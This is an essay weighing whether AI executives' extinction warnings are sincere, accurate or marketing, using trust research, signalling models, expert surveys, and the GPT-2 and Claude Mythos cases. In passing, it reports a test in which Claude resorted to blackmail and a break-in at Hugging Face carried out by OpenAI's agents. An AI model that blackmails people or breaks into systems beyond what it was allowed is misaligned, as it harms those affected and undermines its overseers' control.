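A warning from a company is bad news about its product, and often about its management too. Slovic argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He and his colleagues had shown people 45 statements about a nuclear power plant, such as that its records were well kept or that officials had lied to the government, and asked how much each would change their trust in the plant's managers. Eiser and White re-analysed the data on a scale from −7 to +7 in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (2006). On average, bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points and good news raised it by 3.07.

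Later research suggests that this asymmetry depends heavily on what people already think. Nuclear power was unpopular, so bad news about a plant also confirmed existing opinions. When White and Eiser described similar events in the pharmaceutical industry, which their subjects viewed less negatively, good news raised trust more than bad news lowered it. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's existing trust affected how they responded to new information.

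Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, tested both explanations in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views. Those in the middle still gave more weight to bad news, so Slovic's principle seems to hold for the undecided. Even a disaster may change opinions less than one would think. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and again afterwards, and found only a modest shift against it.

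In an experiment by Siegrist and Cvetkovich, people were more inclined to trust a message that a food colouring was harmful than one that it was safe. White and his colleagues later found this pattern only among people who already disliked colourings. By analogy, people who dislike AI may believe a company's warning more readily than its reassurances. The results suggest the same for most Americans, who distrust AI companies.

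Admitting a fault doesn't reliably protect a speaker either. Lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals damaging information about himself before an opponent can. In a Michigan State University thesis on the tactic, Kotowski noted that earlier studies had often produced inconsistent results. OpenAI's July 2026 admission of its part in the break-in is a poor test of the tactic, because Hugging Face had reported the break-in five days earlier.

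A company trying to regain trust may do better to announce a standing policy than to publicise a single good deed. In Slovic's data, good policies, such as careful training of employees, raised trust by 3.64 points, and good events raised it by 2.50. White and Eiser found a proportionally larger gap in a second study designed to test the point, with 1.69 for good policies and 0.83 for good events on a scale from −3 to +3. They reasoned that people can learn about many future occasions from a policy but about only one from an event. However, participants in these studies assumed the policies were real, and people who distrust AI companies may not.

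### "If they believed it, they would stop"

Many people see a contradiction between what AI executives say and what they do. They argue that anyone who really thought their product might kill everyone would stop making it, so executives whose companies are still building AI must not really think so. The argument appeals to people because they can follow it without knowing anything about AI.

Continuing to make a product does not prove that a company's warning about it is insincere. A fisherman may honestly believe that his town is overfishing the bay and still take his boat out every morning. If he stays home, the other boats will catch his share, and he will lose income without saving the fish. He would gladly obey a limit that applied to everybody. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter gives essentially the same explanation, that competition prevents any one company from slowing down alone.

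But the fisherman would say the same thing if he didn't care about the fish and only wanted to seem responsible, so his excuse doesn't prove he is sincere, though he may be.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that when the speaker and the listener want somewhat different things, such talk can still convey information, but only in broad categories, which become fewer as their interests diverge.

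Suppose danger runs from 0 to 1, every level is equally likely, and only the company knows the true level. The public hears the company's message and then chooses how cautious to be. It wants its caution to match the danger, but the company always wants 0.1 more than that, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its smaller rivals. If the public took every number literally, a company that saw a danger of 0.4 would report 0.5. The public would know this and stop taking the numbers literally.

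In this example, the company can credibly say only whether the danger is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). The public responds with a level of caution at the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the danger is exactly 0.3, the company wants a caution of 0.4, halfway between the two responses, so it doesn't care which message it sends. It prefers to say "high" when the danger is greater and "low" when it is smaller, so it has no reason to lie. If the company wants at least 0.25 more caution than the public does, it can't credibly convey even this much, and the public learns nothing about the danger from its warnings.

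The word "high" covers everything from a moderate problem to the worst imaginable one. Stronger language doesn't help a company that foresees a catastrophe stand out, because a company that foresees a moderate problem could use the same language. This cheap-talk argument applies best to executives' forecasts. It doesn't apply when outsiders can repeat a test or inspect the records of an incident, because a company that makes things up then risks being caught.

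A company can also make its warning more believable with a costly signal, an act that is worth its cost only if the claim behind it is true. For example, delaying a new model by three months might cost a company $1 billion in sales. The delay is worth the money if the company expects an immediate release to cost it $2 billion in damages and lawsuits, but it is a waste if the company sees no danger. An outsider who sees the delay can therefore infer that the company is worried.

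A delayed release doesn't show that a company believes its own warning if the delay brings other benefits. If publicity about a model too dangerous to release were worth $1.2 billion, a company that saw no danger would delay too. A company might also delay because it is short of chips, and cite safety because that sounds better. So people who think that talk of danger helps sell the product have a reason to discount some of the company's expensive actions as well as its words. The most convincing action would be expensive and bring the company no attention, but the public would be unlikely to hear of it.

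### How much should a warning change someone's mind?

A warning should persuade a listener less the more often he thinks the company would give it if there were no danger. Suppose that, before hearing a warning, he thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. He also thinks that companies warn 90% of the time when they see danger and, because warnings attract customers and investors, 60% of the time when they see none. Assume for now that companies always judge correctly whether a model is dangerous.

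Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 involve real danger, and the company warns in 90 of them. The other 900 are safe, but the company warns in 540 of them. The listener would hear 630 warnings, of which 90 are true, so a warning should raise his belief that the danger is real from 10% to about 14%. If he thinks that companies that see no danger warn only 10% of the time, he would expect 90 false warnings and 90 true ones, so a warning should raise his belief to 50%.

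The same calculation can include knowledge bias. Suppose that companies warn honestly, as in the second scenario, but that in 30% of the safe cases they sincerely see a danger that isn't there. They would then warn in 34% of the safe cases, and a warning should raise the listener's belief to about 23%.

| What the listener thinks of the company | Warns if there is danger | Warns if there is none | Belief after a warning, starting from 10% |
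|---|---|---|---|
| It often warns without seeing any danger | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| It is honest but sometimes imagines danger | 90% | 34% | 23% |
| It is honest and well informed | 90% | 10% | 50% |

All three listeners heard the same warning and reasoned correctly, and all three became more worried, though the most suspicious became only a little more so. Discounting a warning is therefore different from disbelieving it. A warning would be reassuring only if a company gave it more often when there was no danger than when there was, and hardly anyone believes that.

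The same arithmetic applies to the argument that a sincere company would stop. Suppose an observer thinks an executive is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and that 95% of insincere executives would keep building. If the observer thinks 70% of sincere executives would also keep building because of competition, seeing the executive do so should lower the observer's belief that the executive is sincere only from 50% to about 42%. If the observer thinks just 10% of sincere executives would keep building, that belief should fall to about 10%. The two sides can therefore disagree about the same executive entirely because they make different assumptions about competition.

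People may also discount a warning less as time passes. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first discounted material from sources they thought untrustworthy. Over time, they stopped connecting the material with its source and came to accept more of it. Later researchers often had trouble reproducing this effect. If it holds for AI, someone who dismissed a warning as a sales pitch might remember months later only that AI is supposed to be dangerous.

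### What caused the distrust?

Ng thinks the warnings themselves have damaged trust in AI. In his letter, he complains that a significant part of the public has taken the hype seriously and now thinks AI could end the world, which he calls a self-inflicted wound. He also blames the press, particularly its coverage of the test in which Claude resorted to blackmail. He thinks news reports led people to believe that the model had behaved this way naturally, when skilled researchers had worked hard to pressure it into doing so.

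The investor Gavin Baker similarly accused Amodei in August 2026 of helping to fuel a backlash in the United States, particularly against data centres, with his warnings. Amodei answered on X that his messaging had been about equally balanced between risks and benefits. In the part of his reply that Willison (2026) reproduced, he blamed "a crisis of trust" that goes back decades. He wrote that ordinary people don't trust companies, governments or the technology industry, and always suspect that these groups have found some new way to cheat them. He thought most people now find it deceptive when a company says AI will cure cancer, and that only actually curing cancer would help. He accepted that AI companies, including his own, had not yet delivered on their big promises.

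Ng and Amodei each have a stake in their own answer. Ng runs a business that teaches people to use AI, and fear is bad for enrolment. Amodei would be partly to blame for the backlash if Baker were right. In his letter, Ng cites surveys showing that people distrust AI, but none establishes why. Amodei offers no data on the cause in his reply either.

Ng and Amodei also disagree about how people receive the warnings. Ng complains that the public believes them too readily. Amodei describes a public that suspects the companies of bad motives whatever they say, which would lead people to discount both good and bad news. Both could be right about different people, or even about the same person, who may believe that AI is dangerous but doubt that it will cure anything.

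The available figures slightly favour Amodei. Diario TI's *Dario Amodei admite que la industria de la IA aún no cumple* cites a Pew study from June 2026 in which about six in ten Americans had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it. The companies' warnings about AI are unlikely to explain why more people distrusted the government than the companies. But Americans could have lost faith in the two for separate reasons.

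The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that more than three quarters of Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% distrusted Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg is far better known for social media than for warning about AI, so an executive can be distrusted this widely without being known for such warnings. Amodei's warnings may have made his result slightly worse, but it could also reflect how few young people know much about him.

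The timing of the rise in public concern about AI is weak evidence that executives' warnings caused it. According to The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to half. Chief executives began to warn of extinction in those years, but ChatGPT also came out and millions of people tried AI for themselves. Differences between countries also have several possible explanations. Ng cites a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI, compared with 10% of people in China. The Chinese public may hear fewer warnings from American executives, but China also differs from the United States in its politics, economy and trust in institutions.

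An experiment could separate the two explanations more directly. Researchers could ask people how much they trust companies and governments in general, then randomly assign them to read either an AI company's warning or an ordinary announcement by the same company. Afterwards, they would ask separately about trust in the company and trust in AI. If Ng and Baker are right, people who read the warning should report less trust. If Amodei is right, the warning should make little difference, and people's earlier distrust of institutions should predict most of their answers. Because reading one warning is very different from seeing years of headlines, the researchers would also need to follow the same people over time and record which warnings they had seen.

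## Are the companies' warnings sincere, and are they accurate?

Critics' three main charges are that AI companies' warnings advertise the product, distract people from harm AI is already doing, and help large companies obtain rules that hurt smaller rivals. All three are about motive, so even if the critics are right, the executives may still believe what they say, and the danger may still be real.

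### What the critics say

Some critics argue that AI companies' warnings work as marketing, because a frightening product sounds powerful. The media scholar Michael Serazio made this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, published in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public. He wrote that companies with such enormous valuations need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could cause extinction. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise argued that stories of rogue AI agents generate press and impress investors. Warnings may also attract staff. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's own Frontier Risk Council, said in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026)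 that doomsday arguments help the companies "recruit certain types of folks".

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel described a similar problem in 2021. He used the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's sales claims but calls the technology terrible instead of wonderful. For example, a critic who writes that a social network can control its users' minds is repeating what the network tells advertisers. Vinsel was complaining about academics and journalists, so the term doesn't quite fit AI executives, who are selling the product themselves. But the effect is the same, because anyone who believes the warning also accepts the claim about what the product can do.

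Even Altman has made the marketing charge. In April 2026, he used the phrase "fear-based marketing" about Anthropic's decision to keep its new model, Claude Mythos, from the general public, and compared the decision to announcing that you have built a bomb and then selling people a shelter. Within weeks, OpenAI limited its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to approved defenders. OpenAI may have been copying a successful marketing tactic, or it may have found that a model with these abilities does call for some restriction. Either way, Altman's remark is poor evidence about Anthropic's motives, because he was talking about a competitor.

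Critics who call the warnings a distraction are more concerned with what they leave out. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies to the cigarette executives who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence on smoking by asking for more research. Tobacco companies cast doubt on a present harm, whereas AI companies, in this account, flood the debate with future ones. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that the more people discuss what AI might decide to do, the less they discuss what its makers are choosing to do with it now.

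The third charge is regulatory capture. Andrew Ng explained the mechanism at a conference in New Delhi in October (NDTV Profit, 2026). A company that has spent billions training a model faces a serious threat when someone else releases a comparable one for free, so it has a reason to persuade governments that free models are too dangerous to allow. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made the same accusation against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in 2023. LeCun then worked for Meta, which was giving its models away.

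Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary, made a newer version of the charge. It objected that Amodei's proposed law would rely on outside evaluators, and alleged that many of them have personal or financial ties to Anthropic. If true, this would be a conflict of interest, though a government could deal with it by choosing other evaluators.

These charges seem to conflict. Ng thinks the companies talk about danger to get regulation, while the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an article arguing that such talk helps keep regulators away. Both could be right if the companies want some rules and not others. A company might welcome a licence requirement for very powerful future models, since it can afford the licences, and hope that lawmakers overlook copyright and electricity use. Its lobbying record would be a better test of this than its public warnings.

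### Do the speakers mean it?

In October 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, called all of the charges clearly false. He gave three reasons: experts outside the companies are just as worried, company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

His second reason is the best evidence of sincerity, because Amodei, Musk and Altman all gave warnings before they had a product to advertise. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry, and Alexander links to a 62-page debate from that October between Amodei, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any business in the field, and later agreed to donate $10 million to safety research. Altman gave his warning in 2015, before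 OpenAI existed, and asked for government regulation at the same time.

A person can, however, keep repeating an old belief partly because it has become profitable. Four months after his warning, Altman predicted that AI would probably end the world, but that people would build "great companies" first. He may have been joking. Even so, the remark shows that someone can talk about catastrophe and business opportunity together without having to invent the catastrophe to help the business.

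Former employees provide another kind of evidence, because some of them risked or gave up money to speak out. Alexander mentions that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026. In his resignation posts, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon insisted that the industry's fear "is not a marketing stunt" and that executives tone it down for the press. If he is right, the public warnings understate what the speakers believe, whereas marketing would exaggerate it. But he was describing private conversations, which outsiders can't check.

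Some staff have said similar things without resigning. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The nonprofit Palisade Research also published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10%, which he called absurdly high, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. When marketing came up, Mary Phuong of DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because DeepMind pays her.

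Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and people who work on safety are over-represented, so the interviews can't show what a typical employee thinks. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi attributes the shortage of current employees to companies discouraging them from talking about extinction, mostly through workplace culture and sometimes by withholding permission. He argues that a company using fear as marketing wouldn't silence the staff who are most afraid. That is a fair point, although companies often want to control who delivers even a message they welcome. Hubinger also posted his estimate while working at Anthropic, so the discouragement can't be complete.

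Even some opponents accept that the fear is sincere. *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, from The Dossier, a newsletter that accuses Anthropic of using danger to promote its share sale, says that most people who warn about AI mean what they say. It objects that they think only people like themselves should be in charge.

### How selection changes the evidence

Founders who worried about AI before they started their companies are probably sincere. But that timing also makes their worry weaker evidence that they are right, because the belief influenced their choice of career and didn't come from examining a working product.

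Selection of this kind can fill a company with worried people even if nobody learns anything there. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 computer scientists think superhuman AI is near and dangerous. If 5% of them join an AI company and 0.5% of the other 9,000 do, the company gets 50 worried scientists and 45 others. More than half of its scientists would then hold a view that only a tenth of the profession shares. The number of worried employees at such a company would mostly reflect who applied to work there.

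Selection can also work the other way, because people who think the work is too dangerous may refuse to do it. Robert O'Callahan, whose team at Google DeepMind was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, resigned because he thought progress was already too fast. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Warnings are more informative when they come from people who changed their minds after seeing new evidence. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit, had been worried for years, so his concern alone adds little. But Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Worried people being more likely to join the field cannot explain a change that came later, though Christiano may have misread the evidence.

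### Are outside experts just as worried?

Alexander's first reason would support the accuracy of the warnings, since an academic who sells no AI has less to gain from exaggerating. He relies mainly on a survey by AI Impacts, a research project that has asked researchers about the future of AI since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the survey's fourth round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

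The results support much of his claim. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer to the general version of the question was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18%. Because the question also covers loss of human power, none of these figures is the chance of extinction alone.

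Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited answered. Worried people may have been more willing to respond. If they were twice as likely to do so as everyone else, the true share giving at least a 10% chance would be about a third rather than a half, which is still a great many researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed paper on the previous round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked whether some groups had responded more than others. Such a check can compare researchers by traits such as country or seniority, but not by the opinions of people who never replied.

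The wording of the question also affected the answers. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or disempowerment, depending on which of three versions they saw. The median answer was 5% when the question covered any way AI could cause this, but 10% when it covered only cases where humans could not control AI. The second possibility is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the inconsistency suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported critics' objections to the survey's framing.

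In a stranger example from the 2024 round, respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked when every occupation could be automated, they said 2098. The 56-year gap between these answers is a reason for caution in quoting any one of the survey's numbers as the expert view.

The survey also can't show that outsiders are "just as" worried as insiders, because it would need a good sample of both. AI Impacts thinks researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the conferences it used to find people to survey. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) compared the two groups in 25 interviews. Twenty interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent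 risks, but academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. This small sample suggests that outsiders share the concern but disagree with the companies about the speed of progress, on which the most urgent warnings depend.

Alexander also describes Hinton and Bengio as having no affiliation with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he left in 2023 to warn about AI. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

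Researchers disagree so much that the average may not mean much. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of respondents in the 2024 round put the chance at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* covers a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Three mathematics professors at one Swedish university gave estimates of 60% to 80%, some other respondents thought the evidence for catastrophe was very weak, and others refused to guess.

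Still, disagreement over whether the chance is 1% or 25% doesn't show that the companies made the danger up. Most people would want an aircraft inspected if engineers put its chance of crashing at either figure. The survey is good evidence that concern about catastrophe extends well beyond people with AI products to sell, but poor evidence for any particular probability.

Researchers also rank other problems higher. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% found the spread of false information substantially or extremely concerning, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes a small survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe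 this century. But the danger they named most often for the next ten years was people misusing AI.

### Would it be a sensible plot?

Alexander's third reason is that telling the world your product may kill everyone would be a foolish way to advertise it. The warning gives governments a reason to ban the product and talented employees a reason to leave, and it may frighten off more customers than it attracts. The companies' ordinary advertising is also unlike the warnings. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, which one would expect in advertisements for office software.

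Alexander's evidence about the founders' early beliefs works well against a deliberate conspiracy, but Serazio doesn't allege one. He says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. Suppose ten people start AI companies and five of them sincerely talk about extinction. If investors and ambitious engineers find that talk exciting, those five companies will grow faster, and in a few years most of the industry's leaders will be people who warn about extinction. The warnings would have helped business without anyone lying, and Alexander's evidence can't rule this out.

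The charge that companies want regulation to hold back competitors is harder to dismiss as bad business, because rules can burden a small company far more than a large one. A $10 million audit is a minor expense for a firm with $10 billion in revenue, but more than a firm with $5 million could afford. Some rules would also be especially hard on developers who let anyone download their models. If a law makes developers prevent dangerous uses, a company that runs its model on its own computers can monitor for them and cut off customers, but a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

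However, someone who sincerely feared dangerous models would ask for many of the same rules. A model that helps people make a biological weapon is more dangerous when anyone can download it and remove the safeguards. So a company's support for restrictions on free models fits both explanations, and is weak evidence for one over the other. Its motives would be clearer if it supported a rule that put it at a disadvantage to its rivals, or opposed one that would improve safety but hurt its business.

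### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

If the distraction charge is right, people who hear about extinction will care less about the harm AI is doing now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They randomly assigned people to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Then they asked how worried people were about various dangers.

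Headlines about AI catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, so worrying about one danger from AI doesn't seem to make people worry less about others. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risk, whichever headlines they had seen.

The experiments are strong evidence against one version of the charge. They are weaker evidence about politics, where time is limited. A parliamentary committee can't use the same afternoon to discuss both rogue AI and discrimination by hiring software, and newspapers have limited space on the front page. Hoes and Gilardi also measured reactions to only a few headlines, while the critics are complaining about years of them. To test the political version, researchers could count hearings, articles and bills on present harms before and after a wave of extinction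 warnings. Attention to present harms and to extinction could easily rise together, because frightened legislators may take more interest in AI of every kind.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 is the usual example of an AI company raising a false alarm. GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a piece of text fairly convincingly. OpenAI announced it in February but released only a small version, withholding the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). The company was concerned that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse.

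OpenAI's announcement was milder than the newspaper coverage, which made GPT-2 sound too dangerous to release. The company called its decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It did not claim that GPT-2 threatened human survival. Amodei was one of the model's authors, so critics sometimes cite the episode against Anthropic as well.

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then two young researchers from Brown University had built and published their own copy, using what they estimated was about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also reported research in which readers gave text from the full model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size that was already public. Holding back the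 full model had therefore kept little from anyone who wanted to deceive people.

OpenAI was right about what GPT-2 could do, and outsiders could confirm this once they had the model. Its fear about what people would do with GPT-2 looks exaggerated, given the lack of evidence of misuse. Some misuse may have gone undetected, because a good fake article is hard to recognise, but people would probably have noticed large-scale abuse. The delay can't have prevented much misuse, because the copy was available from August.

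The kind of misuse that OpenAI described did become common several years later, when much better models were cheap and easy to use. OpenAI was right about the danger, but its 2019 warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 itself.

### Claude Mythos and the outside tests

Anthropic made a more specific claim on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had decided against general release because of the model's "large increase in capabilities". It gave access to selected companies and organisations so that they could fix their software first. According to Anthropic, Mythos had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

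Three days later, Olson (2026) described fear as the industry's "ultimate sales pitch" in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. Other objections were more technical. Anthropic could not publish most of the flaws, because attackers would have used them before anyone could fix them, and its human reviewers had checked only 198 of the model's reports at that point. The reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of these, but the claim of "thousands" depended on the unchecked reports being about as good.

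The security company AISLE gave other models the relevant code from some of Anthropic's showcase examples. Small, cheap and freely available models also recognised several of the flaws, which suggested that Mythos was less exceptional than it sounded. But Mythos had to search millions of lines of code for the flaws, which is much harder than recognising a flaw in code that has already been singled out. AISLE sells its own AI security tools, so it had something to gain from the comparison.

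The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provided the most useful check by running its own tests on Mythos. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system to find hidden text. No model could complete exercises at that level a year earlier.

The institute also tested Mythos on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the entire network, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so, and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The test shows that Mythos can complete the attack, but with only ten attempts its success rate is very uncertain, and anything from about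 7% to 65% would be consistent with the result.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and Mythos was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore said it could not be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The results confirmed that Mythos was a real advance over earlier models, but they did not show that releasing it would have led to disaster.

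Mozilla, which had to fix flaws in its Firefox browser, also provided evidence. It said that Mythos had helped it find 271 flaws that it repaired in a single new version, and that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws it had seen. Mythos was doing expert work, but a model can be dangerous without being superhuman, because it can do in hours what only a few people could do before.

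The July break-in at Hugging Face partly answered the objection that tests are easier than real life. OpenAI's agents carried it out, not Mythos, and Hugging Face's staff caught them. But the break-in made it hard to argue that AI models could attack only practice networks.

Anthropic's claim about what Mythos could do has held up much better than OpenAI's fear about GPT-2. Anthropic's prediction that an unrestricted release would cause serious damage is harder to assess, because the company restricted the release. There would be little damage to observe whether the restriction worked or was unnecessary. GPT-2 allowed a cleaner test only because OpenAI eventually released the same model to everyone.

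### Why motive doesn't settle accuracy

A locksmith who tells a customer that her front door is easy to force may believe it, and will also make money if she buys a new lock. He may be right about the door. His financial interest is a good reason to get a second opinion, but that opinion has to be based on examining the door.

The Mythos warning fits this description. Anthropic gained publicity and customers from it, and its claim about the model's abilities was substantially correct. Everything known about Anthropic's leaders suggests they also believed it. Serazio, who makes the marketing charge, accepts that the risks can be both real and profitable. Ng, who calls talk of extinction ridiculous, agrees that important engineering work remains to bring AI systems under control.

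Sceptics of the warnings have interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips on which most AI models run, told a conference in Berlin that the warnings were "cheap" and "made up". Nvidia would lose a lot of business if governments slowed AI down. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, it would refute Huang's as well as Amodei's, and the public could believe nobody in the industry on either side.

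The only direct test of a warning about human extinction is the event itself, and surveys of experts mostly show how much they disagree. But outsiders can separately test parts of the argument for that danger, such as whether models hide what they are doing from the people who supervise them, and how much models speed up the building of their successors. A company that wants people to believe the larger claim could begin by giving outside researchers, whom it does not pay, enough access to test these smaller claims.

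## Which messengers and what evidence change minds about AI danger?

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested two ways of convincing people that AI could cause a catastrophe. A story about a real break-in worked better than warnings from famous executives.

### The Engagious focus groups

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. The firm recruited conservative and liberal men and women to look for a message that would win support for safety rules. In a dial test, people turn a dial while listening to a script to show how they feel about each part.

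The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that make the technology, as a reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face incident. The firm reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Most respondents had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that people had treated as conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

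These results are only suggestive. Engagious gives no group sizes, and a focus group usually has about ten people. If four people accept an argument in one group and seven accept a different argument in the next, chance could easily explain the difference. The firm also didn't assign scripts randomly, since everyone in July heard one and everyone in August heard the other. Between the two rounds, OpenAI gave a public talk about the incident, and people may also have seen other alarming news about AI.

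The script changed in other ways too. The August version admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. The earlier claim had done badly because users didn't think it applied to them, and the new one scored much better. Either change could have made listeners more receptive to what came next.

A proper experiment would run both scripts on the same day and randomly assign people to hear one or the other. It would also need a version in which an executive describes the incident, because Engagious changed the source and the kind of evidence at the same time.

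### Does it matter who is speaking?

A messenger effect occurs when the same message is more or less persuasive depending on who delivers it. One reason to expect this effect with AI is that Americans see AI scientists differently from other scientists. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) used a national probability panel to measure these views on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 being most favourable. They surveyed 1,716 adults in February 2025 about AI scientists and scientists in general, and 1,538 in November 2023 about climate scientists.

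| Average rating | AI scientists | Scientists in general | Climate scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Unbiased in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |

AI scientists trailed scientists in general by 0.59 points on trustworthiness but by only 0.26 on competence. People seem to suspect them of biased reporting more than they doubt their knowledge of the subject. "AI scientists" covers professors as well as company staff, so the survey is only a rough guide to how people see the companies. Opinion of the companies is not much better. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought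 they did.

The lowest score in the table may not make a warning less persuasive, because someone who thinks AI scientists cause unintended harm already partly agrees with a scientist who says that AI could go wrong. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended outcomes.

Politics made little difference to these ratings. In 2025, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did. The gap was 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists. The conservatives in the Engagious groups may therefore have been reacting to Musk, Altman and Amodei personally, and might have listened to a less famous expert.

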